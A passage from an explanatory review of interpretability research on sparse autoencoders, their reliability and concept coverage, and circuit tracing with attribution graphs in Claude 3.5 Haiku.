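In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Variance explained was also much closer between the trained and random versions than between either of them and the control. The researchers tried longer training, on a billion tokens, in two models and got similar results. Loss recovered is not useful for this comparison because a random model predicts text very badly whether or not a dictionary replaces its activations.

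The scores separated trained models from random ones less clearly as the models grew. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference for their one-layer model, and Heap and colleagues found relatively low scores for the random versions of the 70-million-parameter model. Pythia is far smaller than any frontier model, but this trend gives no reason to expect the scores to be more informative in frontier models.

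The features from the random models show how a network that has learned nothing can score well. One feature, from layer 20 of a 6.9-billion-parameter model with random weights, fires on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". It tracks a string of letters regardless of what the passages mean. Text is sparse, because most words are absent from most passages. A random network still gives each word a fairly consistent pattern of activity, and in toy experiments, random networks seemed to preserve the sparsity of their input and sometimes to increase it. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these effects explains their results.

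The trained models still differed from the random ones in the range of tokens that activate a feature. The researchers measured this range with entropy, which is zero for a feature that fires on a single token and rises as its activity spreads over more tokens. In the trained models, entropy increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it stayed lower and did not rise in this way. Only the trained models had features that fired on many tokens and still matched their descriptions. The control's features also had high entropy, but their descriptions were poor, so neither entropy nor description quality is enough alone.

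Heap and colleagues claim that a good average score can't show that a dictionary's features reflect anything the model learned. They do not conclude that dictionaries for trained models are meaningless.

### Random features in a trained model

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran the complementary test, keeping the trained model and randomising the dictionary. They began with artificial data with known true features. Each vector had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 features from a set of 3,200. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

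When some artificial features were much more common than others, as features are in real text, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three designs recovered between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but a related design called BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance. An autoencoder can therefore explain two thirds of the variance while finding almost none of the features. These percentages don't apply to language models, because the artificial features fired independently of one another and real features don't.

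The researchers then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with parts of the dictionary fixed at random values. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting points. In another, the encoder's weights were random, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move only while their cosine similarity to their starting points stayed at 0.8 or more.

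The soft-frozen version performed almost as well as a normal dictionary, explaining 79% of the variance compared with 85% and scoring 0.88 compared with 0.90 on automated interpretability. It did as well or better in a causal editing test, which changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts about Paris stay the same. However, a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, so these features were far from purely random.

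The two fully frozen versions, which are the stricter test, explained only 58% and 60% of the variance and did worse at causal editing. But the version with a frozen decoder matched the normal dictionary on sparse probing, which looks for the single feature that best detects a given concept, such as a positive review. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, one will often fit by chance. Variance explained therefore reveals a fully random dictionary, which some tests meant to measure meaning barely distinguish from a normal one.

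### Different runs find different features

If a dictionary listed the model's own features, training it again should produce roughly the same list. An autoencoder's random starting weights depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed.

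Researchers paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in another, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. By this standard, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for one MLP block of Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

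Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each still had no match in the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. An older design that uses ReLU and a sparsity penalty was more stable across runs than TopK.

Features without a match had lower interpretability scores on average, but some were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The closest available feature in the other dictionary responded to word fragments, often in foreign languages. A single run evidently misses features that people would recognise, so the number of features in one dictionary is a poor estimate of the number of concepts in the model.

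Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and calculated how often each feature in one dictionary reappeared in the other 95. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of the other dictionaries or almost none. The 75% can't be compared directly with the 30% for Llama 3 8B, because the model, the dictionary size and the definition of a match all differ.

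The unstable features mattered much less. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues compensated by switching off four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still reduced variance explained and worsened the model's predictions far more. The unstable features also tended to track surface patterns in the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automated descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

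Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they spanned much the same space in every run. Two dictionaries can divide one region of activity into different features, just as two sets of axes at different angles can describe the same plane. This could happen, for example, if a single concept occupies several dimensions (a feature manifold), because no single set of directions would be the correct one.

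Seed dependence therefore matters less for coverage of variance than for coverage of concepts. Two runs with different seeds can account for the same activity but produce different features for researchers to name.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable dictionary by pooling features from several runs, removing near-duplicates and keeping those that reappeared most often. After brief retraining, it explained almost as much variance as a standard dictionary. Further training made some features less reproducible, which suggests that the less stable directions help with reconstruction.

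The amount of training data also affects the features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature. A dictionary trained on 5 million tokens came close to the 500-million-token one on loss recovered but shared only 2% of its features. One trained on 50 million tokens shared 29%. The features are therefore still changing when the reconstruction score levels off.

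### Absorption and hedging

Even a feature that reappears in every run can have a misleading label. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes two ways this happens.

The first is feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for cities in the United States and another for New York. Both should fire on a passage about New York. But training rewards the autoencoder for activating fewer features, so it can fold the "US city" direction into the New York feature and switch the general feature off for that city. The reconstruction is just as good with one active feature instead of two. The general feature now fires for most US cities but not all, so anyone using it to detect mentions of US cities would miss a few. The Arabic feature's failure to fire on some instances of "al-" looks similar. Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, because they have more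 specific features to absorb the general ones.

The second, hedging, affects dictionaries with too few features to give every concept its own. Suppose concept A appears in 25% of inputs, concept B appears in a fifth of those and never without A, and the autoencoder has only one feature. If each concept has length 1 and the feature points exactly along A, the squared error is 0 when A appears alone and 1 when both appear, which averages 0.05 over all inputs. Tilting the feature so that it contains about a quarter as much of B as of A raises the first error to 0.05 but lowers the second to 0.55, so the average falls to 0.038. The autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues trained on this example learned about this mixture. When two concepts are negatively correlated, the feature for one picks up a negative amount of the other.

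Real dictionaries are almost certainly too narrow in this sense, and most concepts are correlated with others. To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new features to trained dictionaries and continued training. If the old features had contained pieces of the new ones, they should lose those pieces, so the team measured how far the old features moved along the new directions, beyond what chance would produce. The effect was much stronger in dictionaries with 4,096 features or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tested.

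Changing a dictionary's width therefore reduces either absorption or hedging and worsens the other. Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to reduce absorption by requiring the first few features to rebuild the activations on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. A general feature can't easily leave gaps, because the smaller groups lack the specific features that would fill them. But each small group acts as a narrow dictionary, which brings hedging back. Chanin and colleagues reduced the weight of the smaller groups in training so that the two distortions would partly cancel. Autoencoders that gave each group about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one outperformed both standard and ordinary matryoshka autoencoders on several benchmarks, although no single setting can balance the two problems for every feature.

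Results from 2026 suggest that neither the matryoshka design nor more training data is a complete fix. Matryoshka was one of the three designs that recovered under 10% of the true features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data with common and rare features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that absorption did not consistently fall with more training data. Dictionaries trained on at most a tenth of the data often had less absorption than the one trained on all of it.

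## Checking which known concepts have a feature

Korznikov and colleagues could count the features their autoencoders missed because they had made the data themselves. Nobody has a full list of the features in a real language model, but researchers can list things the model demonstrably knows, such as the chemical elements, and look for a feature for each. The share of listed concepts that have a feature is the dictionary's recall. It measures concept coverage directly, but only for the concepts on the list.

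### The London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind on their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. It had three steps:

1. They gave the model a short prompt naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted which features were active on the last token.
2. They took the five most active features and had Claude 3 Sonnet describe what each one responds to.
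3. A human rater read the five descriptions and decided whether any of them singled out the concept, or some subset of it, as the most important part of the feature.

A feature described as "mentions of mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not count as a Feynman feature. Changing "such as" to "especially" would make it just barely count. Most cases were much clearer than this.

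Claude 3 Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. But the largest dictionary, with 34 million features, had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Coverage rose with dictionary size, and Templeton and colleagues concluded that the model has many more features than they had found.

### How common a concept has to be

Whether a concept had a feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training data. Chemical elements that appeared often almost always had one, while those that appeared rarely did not. Templeton and colleagues then tested four families of concepts (elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), with 100 to 200 concepts in each. They chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names and estimated each one's frequency by searching for the name with a space on either side. This sometimes overcounts, since a search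 for the element lead also finds the verb.

All four families gave similar results. For each dictionary, there was a frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a feature, and it was always slightly lower than one divided by the number of live features. That comes to roughly once in a million tokens for the smallest dictionary, once in 2.7 million for the middle one and once in 12 million for the largest. When the researchers multiplied the frequencies by the number of live features, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. As a rule of thumb, then:

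$$N_{\text{live}} \approx \frac{1}{f}$$

where *f* is the concept's frequency per token and *N* is the number of live features needed for an even chance of finding it.

A recall score therefore depends as much on the list as on the dictionary. The largest dictionary would probably score very high on a list of capital cities and very low on a list of London side streets, even though the model represents both. The 60% figure is thus compatible with Olah's estimate that a dictionary of similar size held 1% or less of Claude's features.

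*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) explains why an autoencoder would learn common concepts first. Suppose that a concept without a feature adds 1 to the loss whenever it appears, and that giving it a feature reduces this to a small sparsity penalty λ. If concept *i* appears in a fraction $p_i$ of inputs, its feature reduces the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$. An autoencoder with *N* features therefore has the lowest loss when they represent the *N* most common concepts.

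This assumes that each concept needs only one feature. A concept that occupies several dimensions, such as a position on a circle, can take up dozens, each covering a short arc and reducing the error a little. If the concept is common enough, another feature for it may reduce the loss more than a feature for a rare concept would. In one simulation, a single concept of this kind took up most of a dictionary, and 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts. A billion live features could then fall far short of covering concepts that appear once in a billion tokens.

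Michaud and colleagues do not know whether common concepts take up a growing share of larger dictionaries in real models. It depends on the shape of the concept. When they let the points in their artificial data vary in distance from the centre, extra features soon stopped helping, so training did not favour adding more. The Claude 3 Sonnet results are also mildly reassuring, because the three curves did not drift apart, as they should have if common concepts had done so. However, the test covered only three dictionaries and simple one-word concepts.

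Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, also predict that larger dictionaries add features for more common concepts before rarer ones, but their theorem is much weaker than the rule of thumb. For a dictionary of *n* features, it guarantees a feature only for concepts that are more common, by some constant factor, than all concepts outside the *n* most common combined. If frequency falls with the square of a concept's rank, the number of guaranteed features grows only with the square root of *n*. Dictionaries in their simulations recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

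### The cost of a full dictionary

By the rule of thumb, a dictionary needs about a billion live features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. That is 83 times as many as the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had. If 65% of the features were dead, as in that dictionary, the new one would need nearly 3 billion features in total.

The training data has to grow as well. If an autoencoder must see a concept 1,000 times to learn it (an invented number), a concept that appears once in a billion tokens requires a trillion tokens. Templeton and colleagues reason that the data needed is proportional to the number of features, and the computing cost is proportional to the number of features times the amount of data. Together, these imply that the cost grows with the square of the dictionary's size:

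| Concept appears once in | Live features needed | Size relative to the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary | Training compute relative to that dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million tokens | 12 million | 1 | 1 |
| 100 million tokens | 100 million | 8 | 70 |
| 1 billion tokens | 1 billion | 83 | 7,000 |
| 10 billion tokens | 10 billion | 830 | 700,000 |

The last column is a rough extrapolation that assumes the training method and the share of dead features stay the same. Better methods would lower its values.

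Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set of features, even for one layer. They expected that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model itself. They called this untenable and said the field needed far more efficient algorithms. Their suggestions included learning rare features from less data and using a mixture of experts, which runs only part of a network on each input and so could reduce the compute needed for a large dictionary.

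*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) takes up the second suggestion. A feature's average training signal is scaled by ρ, the fraction of inputs on which it is active, so rare features are learned slowly. The proposed method divides out ρ. This improved the learning of rare features, but the test used artificial data with 16,384 known features and a dictionary of the same size, whereas nobody knows what size to choose for a real model.

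### Missing features and partial matches

A concept without its own feature may still be present in the rebuilt activations as a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent with one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state. Some of the 13 or so missing boroughs may be represented this way, in which case the 60% understates how much of the model's knowledge the dictionary preserves. It would still fairly measure what researchers can find by looking for a feature with the right name, since they wouldn't know which combination to look for.

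The test could also miss existing features because it considered only the five most active on one token, and how strongly a feature activates doesn't reliably indicate its importance. In another experiment, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The feature for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, had one of the five largest effects on the answer but ranked only 70th by activation across the prompt.

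Other choices make the score too generous. The rater accepted features that covered only part of a concept, and large dictionaries contain many such features. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven more specific ones in the largest. Any of the eleven could count as a match for San Francisco, although each might miss most mentions of the city. A match on one prompt also doesn't show that the feature fires reliably elsewhere, which the researchers said was hard to measure at scale.

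A feature may also fire when the concept is absent. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that a feature labelled "code error" fires on many things that are not code errors. Anyone who used it to detect code errors would get too many false positives, and raising the threshold would make it miss some real errors.

Peng and colleagues used a stricter test of whether a feature matches a concept. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole passage into a single vector. They tested the dictionaries on three hierarchies of concepts, covering initial letters, cities and biological species, each running from broad categories to narrow ones. For each concept, they chose the feature that best detected it in one set of labelled examples, then calculated that feature's F1 score on a separate set. F1 is high only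 if the feature fires on most examples of the concept and on little else. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average F1 was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries.

Some broad features got worse as dictionaries grew, then recovered in much larger ones. In a dictionary of 512 features, the best feature for the initial letter "a" detected 96% of the examples starting with "ab". In a dictionary of 2,048, the best one detected only 24%, because a separate "ab" feature had replaced it on such examples. The dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features at once as the largest. This suggests that some of the gaps described under absorption come from limiting active features too tightly, and that a bigger dictionary with a looser limit can close them. The result comes from embedding models, which do not write text, so it may not carry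 over to a model like Claude.

Larger dictionaries also have more chances to match a concept by luck, as the frozen dictionaries in the previous section showed. Researchers can check for this by testing an untrained dictionary of the same size on the same list of concepts. They can also build test data in which they control every concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a benchmark of this kind for vision models. The benchmark combines pictures of distinct objects into collages, then checks whether each kind of object has a feature that fires when it is present.

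### Training on one field's text

If training a full dictionary would take too much compute, a researcher who cares about one subject can try to make that subject more common in the autoencoder's training data. It was not obvious that this would work. Templeton and colleagues had trained their autoencoders on nearly the same mix of text as Claude 3 Sonnet, so they could not tell whether the autoencoders' data or Claude's determined which concepts got a feature. If only Claude's data mattered, changing the autoencoder's would achieve little.

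In September 2024, Trenton Bricken and three colleagues at Anthropic tested whether changing an autoencoder's training data changes which concepts get features. The 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had few features specific to biological weapons. The most relevant ones concerned materials for making dangerous or illegal things in general, including bombs and recreational drugs. After the team added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training mix, the feature that best predicted harmful biology prompts responded to passages about modifying pathogens. Claude 3 Sonnet had not changed, so the autoencoder's training data affects which features it learns. The team presented this as a preliminary result and did not measure what share of a list of concepts had features.

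Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, checked a dictionary of features against the vocabulary of physics papers. They started with about 9,200 tokens from physics papers and used a search model to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text from a general web collection. They then continued training an existing dictionary of 16,384 features for Google's Gemma 2B on the retrieved text. They counted a token in that vocabulary as covered if it was among the ten output tokens that some feature made most likely. The specialised dictionary covered a much larger share of the rare tokens than one trained further on general text. Tokens are a loose stand-in for concepts, since a token may be only a fragment of a word.

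They also tested whether the extra features were useful. A classifier had learned to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. The researchers switched off the features most responsible for this, then measured accuracy on the group the classifier handled worst. Accuracy was 76.0% with general dictionaries, which had 602 features active above a small threshold, and 88.5% with specialised ones, which had 908. But when they retrained the classifier after removing the features, the gap almost vanished, with scores of 89.0% and 89.5% respectively. The underlying model was also tiny, with 70 million parameters.

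Even within one field, an autoencoder will favour the common concepts. Muhamed and colleagues therefore tried replacing the average loss over *N* examples with a "tilted" loss that gives more weight to the worst-explained ones:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,\mathcal{L}_i}\right)$$

If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the ordinary average is 2. With *t* = 2 the tilted loss is 4.3, and as *t* grows it approaches 5, the largest of the four. Training with the tilted loss covered more of the rare tokens, but the features responded to broader sets of inputs and gave less precise control over individual concepts. The method may therefore be useful for detecting rare problems but poorly suited to editing a model.

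In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) conclude that a specialised dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a field requires, which is the most ambitious claim made for such dictionaries. They trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 only on medical text, with about 195,000 examples, mostly exam questions. The resulting dictionaries explained 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's general ones and had features for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. Less of the remaining error was linearly predictable, as one would expect if fewer features were missing.

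A medical dictionary can reconstruct Gemma 2's activations well and have good labels while lacking features for many medical concepts, so the reported reconstruction and label-quality results don't establish how many concepts it covers. Checking that would mean listing diseases, drugs and symptoms that Gemma 2 knows and looking for a feature for each one. Some of the improvement over general dictionaries may come from the uniform format of the questions, which is easier to reconstruct than the varied text those dictionaries handle.

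Specialised training also depends heavily on the text that defines the field. When Muhamed and colleagues trained the dictionary repeatedly on their original physics sample, it got better at similar papers and worse at physics questions written in another style. Someone also has to choose the field in advance, so the method cannot raise recall for concepts that nobody thought to look for.

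## Tracing the computation behind single answers

Suppose a dictionary for the middle of a model has features for Dallas, Texas and Austin, and all three are active when the model correctly names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model may have worked out the state first and then recalled its capital. Or its training data may have included so many similar sentences that "Dallas" and "capital" lead straight to "Austin". The list of active features could be the same either way. Telling these apart requires knowing which features caused which others. A sparse autoencoder can't show this, because it describes activations at particular points in the model, and the computation happens between those points.

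In March 2025, Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for finding what causes a model's output on a single prompt. It replaces the model's MLP blocks with features, then maps how the features active on that prompt influenced each other and the next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) developed the method on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time.

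### Replacing the MLP blocks

MLP blocks are hard to trace because their neurons are nonlinear, so the effect of one input depends on all the others. A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting the whole block's output from its input, using a few active features. In tests on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) found that transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on interpretability, sparsity and faithfulness to the original model.

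Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, $a^{\ell}$ is the list of feature strengths, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the approximation of the MLP block's output. JumpReLU is a version of ReLU that sets a strength to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training minimises the squared error, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

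Letting features write to many layers makes the explanations shorter. For example, the model should complete the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the traced path runs through a long chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version needs only Copenhagen features in layer 1. But in the longer version, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce one another over several layers, and if the original model does this too, the shorter explanation misses it.

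The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. Haiku is the more capable model, and its transcoder had nearly twice the error despite having three times as many features.

### Error nodes and frozen attention

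Ameisen and colleagues built a "replacement model" by substituting features for every MLP block at once. Its attention heads work as usual, but errors in imitating the MLP blocks build up from layer to layer. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the test excluded the easiest tokens.

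Because the copy disagrees with the original half the time, it can't reliably show why the original gave a particular answer. The researchers therefore build a *local* replacement model for each prompt, with two corrections. First, wherever the features' output differs from the real MLP output, they add the difference back as an error node. Second, they freeze attention by recording how strongly each head attended to each token in the original model and reusing those numbers, and they do the same with the divisors that the model uses to rescale its vectors.

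The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on the prompt being traced, because error nodes supply whatever the features miss. The outputs would match even if the features were useless, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. The features should be judged by how much of the computation is left to the error nodes.

### Drawing, pruning and testing the graph

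Freezing attention and rescaling leaves only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers between one feature's output and the next feature's threshold. The direct influence of a source *s* on a target *t* is then a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

A source's influence on a target is its strength multiplied by the combined weight of all the direct routes between them, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. For example, if a "Texas" feature has a strength of 4 and its weight towards a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, its influence on that feature is 2.

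An attribution graph is a diagram of these influences for one prompt and one output token. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the most likely next tokens, and its edges are the influences between them. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher who traces a path back to one can't follow it any further.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. The researchers rank the nodes by their influence on the output along all paths, keep those that account for about 80% of that influence, and then prune the edges in a similar way. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and all but about one in 500 edges. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so a person groups those with similar roles into "supernodes". For example, in a prompt about the made-up "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the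 word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The person groups them into one supernode because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym.

The graph describes the local replacement model, and the original model may work differently. To check, researchers intervene in the original, usually by forcing a group of features to a negative multiple of its normal strength, and see whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts. For the sum 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing the features for numbers ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model were adding 9 to 9 in the last column. Suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 there would give 92. The test supports the two separate paths, but not a precise account of how each one works.

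Broader tests had similarly mixed results. The influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model and compared the effects. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries gave better reconstructions but did slightly worse on the direction of the effects and clearly worse on their size. Higher coverage of activity may therefore come with a less faithful account of the mechanism.

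### Two scores for a graph

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph runs through features instead of error nodes. For both, they take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1. The table below shows an invented graph for the Dallas prompt, with three feature nodes and one error node.

| Node | Where its input comes from | Influence on the answer | Input not from the error node |
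|---|---|---|---|
| Output "Austin" | 60% "say Austin", 20% "Texas", 20% error | 1.00 | 80% |
| "say Austin" | 50% "Texas", 30% "say a capital", 20% error | 0.60 | 80% |
| "Texas" | 80% the token "Dallas", 20% error | 0.50 | 80% |
| "say a capital" | 100% the token "capital" | 0.18 | 100% |

Each path from a node to the output contributes the product of its edge weights, and the node's influence on the answer is the sum of these contributions. "Texas" has a direct edge to the output with weight 0.20 and a path through "say Austin" that contributes 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30, so its total influence is 0.50.

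The replacement score is the share of the influence that travels from the prompt's tokens to the output through features alone. "Dallas" contributes 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 and "capital" contributes 0.18, so the score is 0.58. The other 0.42 starts at the error node. The score is also the probability that a random walk backward from the output ends at a token in the prompt. Each step goes to one of the current node's inputs, chosen at random in proportion to its share of the influence, and the walk ends at the error node the other 42% of the time.

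The completeness score gives partial credit. It is the average of the last column, weighted by each node's influence:

$$\frac{1.00(0.8) + 0.60(0.8) + 0.50(0.8) + 0.18(1.0)}{1.00 + 0.60 + 0.50 + 0.18} = \frac{1.86}{2.28} \approx 0.82$$

The scores differ because losses compound along a path. If every step loses 20% to error nodes, a chain of two steps keeps 64% of the influence and a chain of four keeps 41%, although completeness is 80% for both.

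For one prompt in the 18-layer model, the cross-layer transcoder's graph scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. The graph from per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features scored 0.78 on completeness but only 0.37 on replacement. Paths are also longer in per-layer graphs. On another prompt, their average length was 3.7, compared with 2.3 in the cross-layer graph.

Pruning also lowers the scores, because the removed nodes count as errors. On a prompt with another acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The default setting left 55 nodes, with a score of 0.70. A graph with 27 nodes was much easier to read but scored 0.58.

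These scores come closer to measuring coverage of computation than variance explained does, but they still overstate it. They count features that nobody can interpret. They also leave out how the model computes its attention patterns, which are frozen, so a graph could score close to 1 while missing the most important step.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues computed, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activate others that push the model to name a capital. Both paths lead to "say Austin" features, which raise the probability of "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Haiku seems to work out the state and use a shortcut at the same time.

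The interventions support the two-step path. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model output something other than a capital.

The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not lead the model to name California's capital. Swaps where the substitute was not a US state needed a stronger intervention.

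Lindsey and colleagues put the most weight on changes in the model's output, because changes in the other features are weaker evidence. The intervention holds the model's activity fixed up to a chosen layer, so the effects on features before that layer automatically match the graph.

The simplified diagram of this case leaves out a great deal. It doesn't explain why the attention heads carried information about Dallas to the end of the sentence, because attention is frozen. One feature in the "Texas" group responds to law and government in Texas, which the label doesn't show. Haiku also has a late feature that makes "Austin" *less* likely when it is the probable next word. The researchers suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but they aren't certain what role the features play or why they are so common. The diagrams also usually omit the many features in a typical graph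 that do something necessary but obvious, such as registering that a prompt is about mathematics.

### A quarter of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas prompt, although they found this hard to quantify precisely. The researchers judged success themselves, and the figure is a share of prompts, not of Haiku's computation. Even for the successful prompts, they consider what they found a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The figure may have inspired the 15 to 25% range that people quote for frontier models, since it matches the top of that range, but this is a guess.

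The work is also slow. A trained researcher can sometimes spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours, but the interventions take more time. Anthropic's summary post, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, gives a figure of a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph explains a single token, and at two hours each, 1,000 graphs would take one person 2,000 hours, or about a year of work.

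Ameisen and colleagues list the main reasons why the method fails:

- The crucial step is in the attention patterns. Asked in which year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this back to the "B" in the question without explaining how the model knew that 1945 was correct.
- Error nodes take over. Haiku refused a request to write malware that the user had disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what set off the refusal.
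- The explanation depends on a feature being inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that features for familiar names switch off. Graphs show only active features by default, so they miss this unless the researcher already knows what to add.
- The features are too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Grouping features by hand gets around this but loses information.
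- The graph is too complicated to condense into a short account, a problem that gets worse as prompts get longer.
- The transcoder produces the right output by a different mechanism from the original model's.

Even a successful graph covers only one prompt. The transcoder does have fixed weights between its features, which should in principle describe the model's behaviour on any prompt. But millions of features share the residual stream, so many pairs that are never active together still have large weights between them. These weights have no effect in practice, and Ameisen and colleagues found the weights as a whole hard to interpret. They had more success with the addition of two numbers below 100, which, unlike most subjects, has a complete and orderly list of possible inputs. They ran all 10,000 sums and studied only the features that these activated. Most of the connections between those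 features made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feeds into features for sums of 15, 25 and so on.

### Restoring attention

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the first of these failures in July 2025. An attention head decides where to look by computing a score for each pair of tokens. One token is the query, which is collecting information, and the other is the key, which may supply it. Apart from details such as the tokens' positions, the score depends only on their two residual stream vectors. If a dictionary breaks each vector into features, the score breaks into pairs of features:

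$$\text{score}(q,k) = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i^{(q)} a_j^{(k)}\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

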